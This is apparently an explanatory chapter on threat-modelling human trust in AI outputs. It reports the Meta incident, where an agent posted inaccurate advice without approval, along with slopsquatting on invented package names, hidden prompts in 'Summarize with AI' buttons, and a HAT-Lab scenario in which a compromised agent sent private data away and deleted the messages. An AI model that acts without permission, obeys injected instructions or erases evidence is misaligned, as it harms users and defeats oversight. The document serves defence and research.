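ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* puts the exposure at over two hours, but its date is unclear. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026) gives 18 March, while the news report it quotes places the exposure in the week before. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, citing Meta's internal report, and Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026), citing an employee, both say that other, unspecified faults contributed.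 It would therefore be too strong to say that the bad advice alone exposed the data.

The procedure can still be filled in, provided that the analyst keeps reported facts apart from guesses.

| Step | What the reports establish | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and what it protects | An employee acted on technical advice, and sensitive data became open to unauthorised engineers | The action changed access permissions, or a system that enforces them |
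| Path | Forum question, engineer's request, agent, forum post, employee who had asked, internal systems | The agent had standing permission to post under the engineer's request |
| Trust boundaries | The agent's reply reached the forum without approval; the asker then acted on it | Nothing forced a second person to approve the asker's change |
| Origin of the wrong output | The agent's advice was inaccurate | Model error is likeliest, but outdated internal documents or a badly worded request would also fit |
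| Reasons for accepting it | A footer marked the post as AI-generated, and Meta says the employee knew it came from a bot | The advice looked credible on a forum where colleagues answer each other, and checking it would have taken time |
| Later detection and spread | Exposure lasted about two hours and other faults contributed | Monitoring or a colleague noticed the access; with no outside party involved, the harm stayed within the company |

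The footer matters because labelling is a common recommendation. In a statement quoted in full in Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, a Meta spokesperson said that the employee "interacting with the system" was fully aware of dealing with a bot, and cited that employee's reply on the thread. It is unclear from the statement whether this was the engineer or the asker, though a reply on the thread fits the asker better. If it was the asker, the label had made the source clear and the employee followed the advice anyway.

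The spokesperson added that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted had "known better, or did other checks". That is probably true, but it covers only the engineer's part. A threat model also has to explain why one employee's mistake could expose the data to so many others, and why the exposure lasted two hours. An automatic alert whenever a group gains access to user data would have shortened the exposure even if nobody had been more sceptical of the agent. Meta may already have had a similar alert, and it may have ended the incident.

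Meta also argued in its defence that a human could have given the same bad advice. Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026) quotes The Verge's account of this, along with The Verge's reply that a human might have tested further and used more judgement before sharing the advice. Since colleagues also give bad advice, it is worth requiring someone else to approve any change to who can see user data, whatever the source of the advice. But the engineer who consulted the agent would ordinarily have read its answer and decided whether to pass it on. When people answered the questions, nobody had needed to make this check a written rule, and the agent bypassed it by posting directly.

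Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent at Meta needed no privileged access and "just needed a human to trust its output." The agent didn't have to touch the exposed systems, because the employee's permissions were enough. An inventory of what the agent itself could change would have missed this route through the employee, which is a good reason to do more than restrict an agent's permissions.

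### Human review without details

The most common mistake in a threat model is to list "human review" as a control without specifying what the reviewer can see, how long they have, and what they would compare the output with. Maria's manager counted as human review, but he saw one page of finished prose, spent about a minute on it, and had nothing to compare it with.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight" because they keep up the appearance of control when the reviewer cannot, in practice, judge independently. They may be the norm. Green (2022), as described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), compared 41 government oversight policies with research on how people use computers and concluded that people generally could not perform the functions the policies gave them. Developers still rely heavily on human review.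 *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, of which 74% depended primarily on human evaluation.

A busy reviewer can look thorough, so it's easy to overlook that they have nothing to compare the output with. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident in their reviews but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of gathering evidence that would have revealed a particular fault. Similarly, Maria's manager could proofread the policy carefully and still not discover that a regulation it cites doesn't exist.

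Reviewers also run out of time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when AI agents produce more than people can review. Repeated requests wear down reviewers' attention until they approve by reflex, and this can go unnoticed for a long time before anything fails. An AI system's average accuracy is a poor guide to how much review time to set aside. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports one comparison in which two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability.

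*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) pairs each condition for effective review with something an organisation can measure. For time, the organisation can compare the median length of a review with the time available before the action goes ahead. If a competent reviewer would need more time than is available, the paper recommends removing the action from the approval queue and putting it under limits fixed in advance. For information, an auditor can look for missing fields in the records of past decisions. For vigilance, the organisation can count how many deliberately planted errors the reviewer catches.

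A reviewer who spots an error must also be able to stop it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends checking whether a rejection blocks every path to the action, and whether a modified action needs new approval. At Maria's firm, the records team might already be working from the draft policy when the manager rejects it. Or Maria might correct the amount on a rejected payment form and send it straight to the bank with the account number still wrong.

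The firm could avoid these problems by replacing "manager reviews the policy" with "Before the policy takes effect, the manager looks up the cited section in the public database of legislation and checks that the retention period there matches the policy's. The manager is given fifteen minutes for this. The records system will not schedule shredding until the manager has entered the section number and the period found there." Someone can then test whether the control works, and it will be obvious if the manager doesn't have fifteen minutes for the check.

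### Two reviewers who read the same summary

Multiplying two reviewers' miss rates can understate how many errors both will miss when they rely on the same AI output. Firms that distrust one reviewer often add another and make this calculation. If each reviewer independently misses 30% of errors, both will miss only 9%. Now suppose both read an AI-written summary of a contract instead of the contract itself. In 20% of the cases where something is wrong, the summary omits the clause that would have revealed the error, so neither reviewer can catch it. In the remaining cases, each independently misses one error in eight. Each reviewer still misses 30% overall, but both miss about 21%, more than twice the figure the firm expected. A third reviewer reading the same summary would reduce this only to just over 20%.

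*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI programs that review AI-written code. Using models from different companies makes their errors less alike, but a reviewer that sees only the code still can't find a requirement that nobody wrote down. The paper concludes that reviewers need both diversity and an outside reference, and people who review an AI's work seem to need the same. Having both a lawyer and an accountant read the summary would add diversity, and giving one of them the contract would add the reference.

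Real independence helps, though less than the multiplication suggests. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of combining people with AI, using ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin cancer and deepfakes. In the usual one, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the other, the person and the AI judge the case separately, and a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks any tie. Separate judgement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

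The result reversed when the AI was wrong, which is the case that matters most in a threat model. Separate judgement was then about 12 points less accurate than the usual arrangement. People who had seen wrong advice that contradicted their own correct answer kept their answer 80% of the time, whereas tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. Nobody had influenced the tiebreakers, but they tended to make the same mistakes as the AI, probably because some cases are hard for everyone. Separate judgement was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. On Berger and colleagues' figures for right and wrong advice, it would lose this advantage if the AI were right less than about 53% of the time.

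An attacker could push the share well below that for the few decisions worth attacking. But a planted error need not fall on a hard case. A false account number may be obvious to anyone who opens the supplier's record, so independent reviewers could do much better against it than they did against the AI's natural mistakes. Berger and colleagues' data include no attacks, so we can't tell from them which effect would be larger.

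People can also share errors without using AI. In *Tool and Trainer* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, every group's combined judgements were less accurate than they would have been if its members' errors had been independent. This included the control group, which had no AI. The group that had AI help on the first fifteen cases and none on the next fifteen shared fewer errors on those later cases than the control group did. Using AI therefore doesn't necessarily make people's mistakes more alike, at least once they go back to judging cases for themselves.

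For the invoice job, the firm could have Maria check the form against the email while a colleague, who sees neither the form nor Maria's decision, checks the bank details against the supplier's record. The threat model should list the documents each of them opens. If both lists contain only the assistant's form, the firm should not multiply their miss rates to estimate how often both would miss an error.

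## Attacks that work through users' trust in AI

Ordinary errors can occur in any AI output, but an attacker can target the outputs that people don't check. Suppose Maria handles equal numbers of legal answers and payment forms from an AI. She checks nine in ten of the answers but only one in ten of the forms, and she always spots an error when she checks. If errors occur at random, she catches half of them. If a fraudster puts every error in a payment form, she catches only one in ten, even though she is working as carefully as before. A firm that tested her with randomly placed errors would overestimate how well she protects it against fraud.

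*Position* draws on earlier research to suggest which outputs people check least. In low-risk work such as sorting email, users often accept suggestions without scrutiny, so an attacker can make cruder, more frequent attacks. Users look more closely at slow, costly decisions such as financial approvals, so an attacker needs subtler errors there. Under time pressure, people may skip the check even when the stakes are high. Users also relax after a run of correct answers, so the timing of an attack matters. In the paper's simulations, attacking more often was not always more effective, since visible failures make users stop relying on the system. The simulated users followed the model's assumptions, so these results are a reason to test for such effects in real people, not yet evidence that they occur.

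### Invented software packages

Programmers usually rely on packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published. They install these by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Almost anyone can publish a package under an unclaimed name, and installing it can run the publisher's code on the programmer's computer.

When a coding assistant invents a package name, the installation normally fails and the programmer loses a few minutes. If an attacker has registered that name, as in OWASP's scenario, the attacker's package installs without the error message that would have shown the programmer the assistant's mistake.

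*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama et al., 2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025) measured how often models invent package names. Sixteen models produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Some prompts were popular questions from a programmers' forum, and a language model wrote the others from descriptions of widely downloaded packages. The models recommended packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of those recommendations named packages missing from the registries' lists. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for open-source models. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names. The true rates may have been higher, because an invented name that someone had already registered would have counted as real.

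To exploit invented package names, an attacker needs ones that the model repeats. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. A large share of these errors are therefore repeatable, and an attacker with access to the same model can find them before a victim does.

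Newer models still invent software packages. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, about the same as for the best models of 2024. The one open-weight model in the group, from DeepSeek, was no longer an outlier. The prompts had been public since January 2025, so the models may have trained on them, which would make these rates misleadingly low. Smaller models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models invented an average of 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended, and 11.5% when given retrieved information.

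All five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' products. Not all of the names are available, because four belong to a namespace that another organisation controls and PyPI blocks some others. Registration also seems uncommon. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered within about six months, and one of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers sometimes register such names to protect people. However, at least 23 names that the models suggested had belonged to malware that the registries had since removed.

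In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered an npm package name that a model had apparently made by combining the names of two real packages. This is the best-documented case of the year, and it ended harmlessly because Eriksen registered the name before an attacker did. According to Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution* (2026), the name first appeared in a single batch of AI-written instructions for AI agents, which no human had reviewed. Other developers copied the files until the name was in 237 code repositories and agents were trying to install it daily. The name spread this far after one missed review, and the developers who copied the files may never have seen it, let alone decided to trust it. Xygeni also describes a malicious package published under a name that models produce in place of a real one.

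Checking that a package exists stops working as a precaution once someone registers the name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) examined coding models that run on a user's own computer. An automated classifier flagged 179 of 823 package recommendations as invented, but about half of the flagged names existed on PyPI. The classifier had flagged those because their descriptions looked suspicious, which doesn't prove that they were malicious, and some were old or informal names for legitimate projects. Still, a programmer who checked only for existence would have accepted all of them. An employer's list of approved packages avoids this problem because a newly registered name won't be on it.

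### Hidden influence on recommendations

Biased recommendations are harder to check than invented packages. If Maria asks her assistant which of three suppliers looks most reliable, there may be no correct answer to compare its reply with. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to exploit this with "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages, which carried hidden instructions telling the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The count covers attempts, whether or not they changed any recommendations. Maria would find it hard to notice a successful attempt, since the favoured supplier might be respectable and only slightly worse than the alternative.

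### The HAT-Lab experiment

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an attacker has compromised their AI assistant. They built a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory) and recruited 303 people online. Each person worked through three of nine scenarios, such as choosing a job candidate or preparing a medical report, with help from an AI agent. The agent was compromised in every scenario. In one, it favoured an applicant whose CV contained text meant only for the agent. In others, it overstated a patient's risk of depression, recommended a malicious software package, or quoted too high a fare for one taxi service so that a rival looked cheaper.

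Participants then said whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. Li and colleagues counted "Yes" or "Unsure" as perceiving the attack, and counted the attack as identified only if the participant also correctly described what was behind it. Among participants who had seen only a general notice at the start, 8.6% perceived an attack and 2.7% identified it. Across all participants, including those who saw stronger warnings, 14.1% perceived one.

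The looser measure may be more useful in practice. If Maria feels uneasy about an invoice and phones the supplier, it doesn't matter that she can't explain the fraud. But many people who answer "Unsure" would probably approve the payment anyway. Both figures also measure whether participants noticed the manipulation, not whether it caused harm. A participant could miss it and still choose a different job candidate.

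The rates are probably shares of tasks, although the paper describes them as shares of participants. Elsewhere Li and colleagues place 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, in the group that perceived an attack, which makes sense if each person had three chances to notice one. The paper also gives conflicting sizes for the three warning groups, with 101, 103 and 99 in the description of the design but 183, 60 and 60 in the results. Comparisons between the groups therefore need some caution.

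Technical expertise did not help. In the group with the general notice, technical professionals noticed 6.8% of attacks and everyone else noticed 9.6%. When the agent recommended a malicious package, none of the professionals noticed anything wrong, compared with 8.1% of the others. In a task assessing a candidate's code, 9.1% of the professionals and 13.5% of the others noticed the attack. Li and colleagues suggest that experts focus on the quality of the agent's output and don't question how the agent produced it. That may be right, but the differences rest on very few cases, so they are weak evidence that the experts did worse.

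The stronger warnings were a small reminder beside every answer and an alert that interrupted the user's work when the output looked suspicious. Participants noticed 20.0% of attacks with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. Only 24% of those who got the general notice had registered it. People who saw the stronger warnings and still missed the attack often reported trusting AI systems more afterwards. One said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety." They seem to have taken the warning as evidence that someone was looking after security.

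The alert worked best where checking was easy. It raised the share of participants who noticed the attack from 6.3% to 40% in the cover letter task and from 9.8% to 50% in the web search task. The share rose only from 7.9% to 15% in the travel task, where participants had to work through prices and options, and from 9.3% to 15% in the email task. If the alert group had 60 members, each of its percentages is based on about 20 people, so 15% is three people. Ease of checking plausibly explains the difference, but the nine scenarios differ in many other ways. The researchers also planted the attacks themselves, whereas a real alert would have to detect an attack first. It would sometimes raise false alarms, which might teach people to dismiss it.

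In the two groups with stronger warnings, more than 90% of participants who had perceived an attack said they would be more cautious in future. Li and colleagues see this as support for training people with simulated attacks. But such self-reports may be unreliable. Before the tasks, 75.9% of participants said they often checked AI output, and those who said they checked more were no better at perceiving attacks (8.26% against 8.22%).

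It is also unclear how well a 40-minute session with unfamiliar documents predicts behaviour at work. Maria knows her suppliers and might recognise a strange account number. But months of good results from her assistant could make her less watchful than a participant who first used the agent that afternoon. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

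An attacker may be able to influence an assistant's explanation for an answer without changing the answer. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) examined how far a persuasive explanation can sustain trust in a wrong answer. They showed each of 205 people 40 exam-style questions, along with an AI's answer and a short explanation for each question. Ten answers were right and thirty were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7.

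A language model wrote the explanations to order, varying four features: the type of reasoning (an analogy, say, or a series of steps), the evidence (such as citations or equations), the tone, and whether the presentation used visual emphasis. Fan and colleagues measured the effect with what they call the trust miscalibration gap:

*gap = average trust in wrong answers with adversarial explanations − average trust in right answers with benign explanations*

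A positive gap means people trust wrong answers more than right ones. A gap of zero is already bad, because people then rate right and wrong answers alike. Well-calibrated users would produce a large negative gap.

In about 65% of cases, participants said they based their rating mainly on the explanation. Average trust in those cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a gap of 0.06. When participants said they relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. The small gap in the first group is less striking than it looks, because participants gave their reasons after reading the explanation. Those who recognized a bad explanation might well have said they relied on their own knowledge, which would remove the more discerning ratings from the first group.

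Difficulty made a large difference. On easy questions, wrong answers scored 3.69 and right ones 4.98. On hard questions, participants trusted the wrong answers slightly more. The subject mattered as well:

| Subject | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
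| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |

Fan and colleagues think that people can scrutinise reasoning in mathematics or law, but are more easily swayed by authoritative-looking facts in medicine or business. If so, the result for law is not very reassuring in Maria's case, because her seven-year retention period came as a figure and a citation, with no reasoning to scrutinise.

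The most persuasive explanations resembled expert writing, with citations or statistics in a neutral tone. Flattery and sympathy were generally less persuasive. The best combination of features produced a gap of +0.91, but there were 126 combinations with only about 50 adversarial ratings each, so chance probably explains part of its lead. The gap is also between a wrong answer with its explanation and a right answer with its explanation, so it can't separate the effect of an attacker's wording from that of the fluent explanations a model gives for its ordinary mistakes.

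Fan and colleagues name people with less formal education, younger people and those with high initial trust in AI as the most vulnerable. Participants aged 18 to 24 rated wrong answers only 0.14 points below right ones, compared with 1.07 points for those aged 65 and over. The gap was 0.19 points for the least formally educated group and 0.56 for people with a bachelor's degree. The evidence is weaker for people with high initial trust. Participants with the strongest initial trust rated wrong answers relatively high, at 4.61, but they rated right answers 5.78, so they told the two apart better than most. They are at greater risk only if people act whenever their trust passes some fixed level.

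HAT-Lab found the opposite for both age and education. Participants under 35 perceived more attacks than older ones (9.43% against 5.49%), and people with a master's degree or doctorate perceived fewer than those with less education (4.64% against 10.68%). The different tasks may explain the conflict, since education helps people answer exam questions but may do little to help them notice a compromised agent. Either way, a firm has no good basis for using age or qualifications to decide whom to watch.

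Participants lost nothing by trusting a wrong answer, and the study measured how much they trusted the answers, not whether they would act on them. Three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and average trust fell from 4.9 to 4.5 over the session. A real attacker might plant one wrong answer among hundreds of right ones, which would give users far less reason to become suspicious. But professionals with relevant knowledge and something at stake might be harder to persuade.

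### How these attacks differ from phishing

In phishing, an attacker sends a message that poses as trustworthy, and the recipient has to judge it. Li and colleagues point out that someone who uses an assistant has delegated a task to it, so they ask "Is this done?" rather than "Is this safe?" Here the attacker deceives the assistant first, and the falsehood reaches the user as part of work they asked for.

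Maria might notice an odd address in a fraudster's email, but she sees only the payment form. Trials of phishing training test how well people spot suspicious messages, a skill Maria can't use on a message she never opens.

Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* describes a campaign that began in December 2025, in which attackers placed harmful advice in public AI conversations and got those conversations to appear in ordinary search results. Mac users who followed the advice installed malware that steals passwords and other data. TechRadar's *New MacOS malware exploits trusted AI and search tools* notes that the victims were looking for help with a real problem. The conversations were on the genuine ChatGPT and Grok sites, so the usual advice to check the web address would not have helped. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* cites reports of further variants in August 2026.

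None of this shows that people fall for compromised assistants more often than for phishing, because neither HAT-Lab nor the study of explanations included a phishing condition. Some phishing also exploits existing trust, for instance when a criminal writes from a colleague's hijacked account. This kind of phishing is probably the most similar to an attack through an assistant.

An attack through an AI agent can leave less evidence than ordinary phishing. A phishing email usually stays in the inbox, where the recipient or an investigator can look at it again. In HAT-Lab's email task, the agent sent private information to an attacker and then deleted both the request and its own reply. If Maria's assistant can delete messages from the payments inbox, the firm should keep copies of incoming invoices somewhere the assistant can't access.

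## Measuring how often people accept wrong outputs

An employer can learn very little about how well Maria guards against wrong outputs by counting how many of the assistant's answers she accepts. If four of the 200 answers she gets a year are wrong and she accepts 196, she may have rejected all four wrong answers, or she may have rejected four good ones and accepted every wrong one.

### Two acceptance rates

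The employer should always report two figures together. Acceptance when wrong, the share of wrong outputs that people accept, measures overreliance. Acceptance when right, the share of right outputs that people accept, falls when people under-rely on the system.

Either figure can easily be improved by making the other worse. A clerk can get a perfect 0% for acceptance when wrong by rejecting everything, or a perfect 100% for acceptance when right by accepting everything. Less extreme cases are harder to spot. Two clerks might both accept 20% of wrong answers, while one accepts 95% of right answers and the other only 30%. A report that gave only the 20% would make them look equally good, although the second clerk rejects most of the right answers and so loses most of the assistant's value.

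People can also accept an AI's answer without relying on it. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that simple agreement can't distinguish someone who followed the AI from someone who already held the same view. Some researchers therefore ask people for their own answer first, then show them the AI's answer and count how often they switch. But committing to an answer first may make people think harder than they would at work. Agreement is usually good enough for estimating losses, because a wrong retention period does the same damage whether or not Maria already believed it. The distinction matters more when the firm chooses a remedy, because making the assistant less persuasive won't help someone who was already wrong.

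People often keep some parts of a long answer and drop others. The simplest way to handle this is to track one false statement and check whether it appears in the finished document.

A test should also let people say they are unsure about an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people questions about films, on visual details so minor that the AI's advice was nearly always wrong. In one experiment, with 812 participants and no money at stake, people without AI declined to answer 17% of the time, and people with access to it 1% of the time. The share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. A test with only "accept" and "reject" options would not have measured the drop in people's willingness to say they didn't know.

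### From acceptance to expected loss

Acceptance when wrong is one factor in a simple estimate of risk:

*expected loss = uses × error rate × acceptance when wrong × chance that no later check catches the error × loss per error*

Measuring how often users accept wrong answers splits the reviewers' miss rate in the earlier loss formula into two parts, the share of wrong answers the user accepts and the share of those that later checks miss. If Maria gets 200 answers a year, 2% are wrong, she accepts 80% of the wrong ones, later checks miss half of those, and each remaining error costs $5,000, the expected loss is $8,000 a year. Halving any one factor halves the loss, so the firm can start with whichever is cheapest to change.

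The firm should make a separate estimate for each kind of task. If Maria is least careful with payment forms, where the losses are largest, multiplying the averages for all her work will underestimate her expected losses. The firm must also estimate the chance that a later check fails from errors that the first person accepted, because two reviewers tend to miss the same ones.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that organisations take a random sample of AI outputs and record what kind of human review each one had, any defects people later found, how severe they were and how long they took to find. These records would miss defects that nobody noticed. They would also make recent work look better than it is, because people have had less time to find its defects.

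The loss from rejecting right answers equals uses × share of outputs that are right × share of right outputs rejected × loss per needless rejection. If Maria rejects 7% of her 196 right answers and spends half an hour redoing each one, she loses about seven hours a year. That time is worth much less than $8,000, but needless rejections could easily cause the larger loss in a job where errors do little harm.

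### The cognitive surrender experiments

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured both rates by controlling when an AI assistant was wrong. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind easily and the right one takes some thought. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

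In Study 1, 359 people took the test in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone, and the other 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much as they liked. For each question, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed it 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. The group without AI answered 45.8% of questions correctly. The group with AI answered 71.0% correctly where the chatbot had the right answer and 31.5% where it had the wrong one. The AI group's figures include questions on which people never opened the chat.

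The 79.8% overstates how much harm the chatbot did, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves. The group without AI got 54.2% of the questions wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, although it understates the harm because it includes questions people answered without opening the chat. If they did as well on those questions as the group without AI, they got only about 19% right when they opened the chat and it gave a wrong answer.

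Access to the chatbot also raised participants' average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to receive more wrong answers.

People who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow wrong answers, with odds about 3.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in trust. Trust surveys may therefore be more informative about behaviour than Skitka's experiment suggested, but participants completed this one after the task, so their experience with the chatbot could have influenced their survey responses.

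Study 2 added time pressure by giving 228 of its 485 participants 30 seconds for each question, while the rest had no limit. Everyone could use the chatbot except on one randomly placed question, which served as a baseline. Time pressure cut accuracy on that question from 46.9% to 32.6%.

| Condition | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 |
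| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 |

People who had 30 seconds to answer followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice. The difference could be chance, since the study found no reliable evidence that time pressure changed how well people told the two apart. Or people in a hurry may prefer an answer that already feels right. In a third study, combining pay for accuracy with immediate feedback made people follow wrong answers less often, but they still followed some.

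### Sensitivity to error

The last column of the table is a calculation from the published rates. It uses d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory of how well someone distinguishes two kinds of thing, whatever their general leaning towards yes or no. The formula is:

*d′ = z(acceptance when right) − z(acceptance when wrong)*

Here *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For Study 1, *z*(0.927) is 1.45 and *z*(0.798) is 0.83, so d′ is about 0.62. A d′ of zero means someone can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all. At 0.62, someone who saw a right answer and a wrong one side by side would pick the right one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

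A warning that only makes people more suspicious doesn't change d′, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the participants in Study 1 had become suspicious enough to accept only 20% of wrong answers, with d′ unchanged, they would have accepted only about 41% of right ones. To accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones, they would need better evidence or more time to use it.

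The calculation assumes that the plausibility people perceive in answers is normally distributed, with the same spread for right and wrong answers. It also pools people who differ in how readily they accept answers, which tends to make d′ lower than it is for a typical individual. It covers only the questions on which people chose to consult the chatbot. The measure is best used to compare conditions within a similar test, and the value of 0.62 should not be assumed to hold for people in general.

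### When following the system is rational

The same accuracy figures show how often an AI has to be right before access to it helps. If the AI is right a share *p* of the time, average accuracy with access to it is 71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*). This equals the 45.8% that people achieved alone when *p* is 14.3 ÷ 39.5, or about 36%. An assistant that was right more often than that would have raised the average score, even if it was wrong more than half the time.

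That result assumes that people behave the same way at every level of AI accuracy, although the experiment tested only a chatbot that was right about half the time. It also assumes that the AI's errors fall on questions of ordinary difficulty and, most importantly, that every mistake matters equally, which is true of a test score but not of a records policy. If a wrong answer from the AI does more damage than one Maria would have reached herself, perhaps because an official-looking citation stops anyone from questioning it, the break-even point is higher.

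Time pressure can make reliance more worthwhile. For the people in Study 2 who used the chatbot at least twice, the same calculation gives a break-even point of about 44% without a time limit and 35% with one, because they would have done much worse alone under the limit. These people chose to use the chatbot, so the comparison is rough.

When an AI system is very accurate, most of the answers people doubt are correct. In Study 1, where about half the chatbot's answers were wrong, roughly 73% of the answers that people rejected after consulting it were wrong. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in Study 1, but the assistant erred 2% of the time, only about 5% of rejected answers would be wrong. Overriding that assistant whenever in doubt would nearly always discard a correct answer, so it would be better to treat doubt as a reason to check, when checking is practical.

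Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". Because following AI is usually sensible, Marcoccia and colleagues used advice that was nearly always wrong. A high acceptance rate alone therefore doesn't show that someone is careless.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out how much a rational person would check. In his model, finding an error takes κ minutes on average if there is one, an error that gets through wastes *c* minutes later, and fixing one beforehand takes *R* minutes. Checking saves time only if the error rate is above κ ÷ (*c* − *R*). With κ = 5, *c* = 600 and *R* = 10, the threshold is about 0.85%.

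Above that threshold, a worker who knows the AI's true error rate lets through errors in a constant 0.85% of all outputs, however accurate the AI is. When the AI improves, the worker spends less time checking, so the work gets faster but no more accurate. In the model, the share of wrong outputs that the worker accepts therefore rises from about 8% when the AI's error rate is 10% to about 42% when it is 2%. A firm that saw this jump after upgrading its assistant might accuse its staff of carelessness, even though the share of all outputs that were wrong and accepted hadn't changed.

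In the model, overtrust does more harm than distrust. Someone who believes the AI errs ten times less often than it does spends about 12 fewer minutes on each task but loses 33.5 minutes once the later consequences are counted, provided the true error rate is well above the threshold. Someone who believes it errs ten times more often than it does loses about seven minutes. The exact figures depend on the model's assumption about how searching works, and Lijo has tested its predictions only on AI reviewers, not people. The direction of the overtrust effect is more certain, because under any pattern of search, someone who underestimates the error rate will check no more than someone who knows it, and usually less.

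### Testing with seeded errors

Maria's firm can't learn its own acceptance rates from laboratory studies. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that much of the research on human oversight consists of controlled studies with artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. Leading AI developers have begun testing their automated monitors with planted failures, but according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), nobody has yet run, or publicly shared, a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors.

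Airport security offers a precedent. *Airport Passenger Screening* (2003), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, describes a system called Threat Image Projection. It places images of threat objects on X-ray screens during normal bag checks and records whether the screeners identify the threats. Because the system inserts the images, the tester knows the right answer.

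The programme's main difficulty was record-keeping. According to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, airports' results were incomplete in every year GAO examined, because of incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploading. GAO (2016) recommended that the Transportation Security Administration collect complete results and analyse them nationally, and the agency agreed. An employer who relies on busy managers to record test results by hand is likely to have similar gaps.

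*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing judgement about scientific work, recommends establishing the right answer independently, keeping a verified reference copy, and then introducing one known change. For the invoice job, the firm could take a verified payment form and alter one digit of the account number. Someone else should confirm that a careful reviewer could find the error using the documents normally available. The test should also include unaltered verified forms, because without them the firm can't measure how often people accept correct outputs.

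The protocol also compares neutral instructions with an explicit request to audit. If staff find the altered digit when asked to look for an error but miss it in ordinary work, they have the skill and information to catch it, and the problem is attention or time. More vigilance won't help staff who miss it both times.

The choice of errors can determine the result of a test. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), the 36 people who oversaw a coding agent found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, but the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all its requirements at four or five out of five, so asking reviewers how sure they are does not replace testing whether they catch errors.

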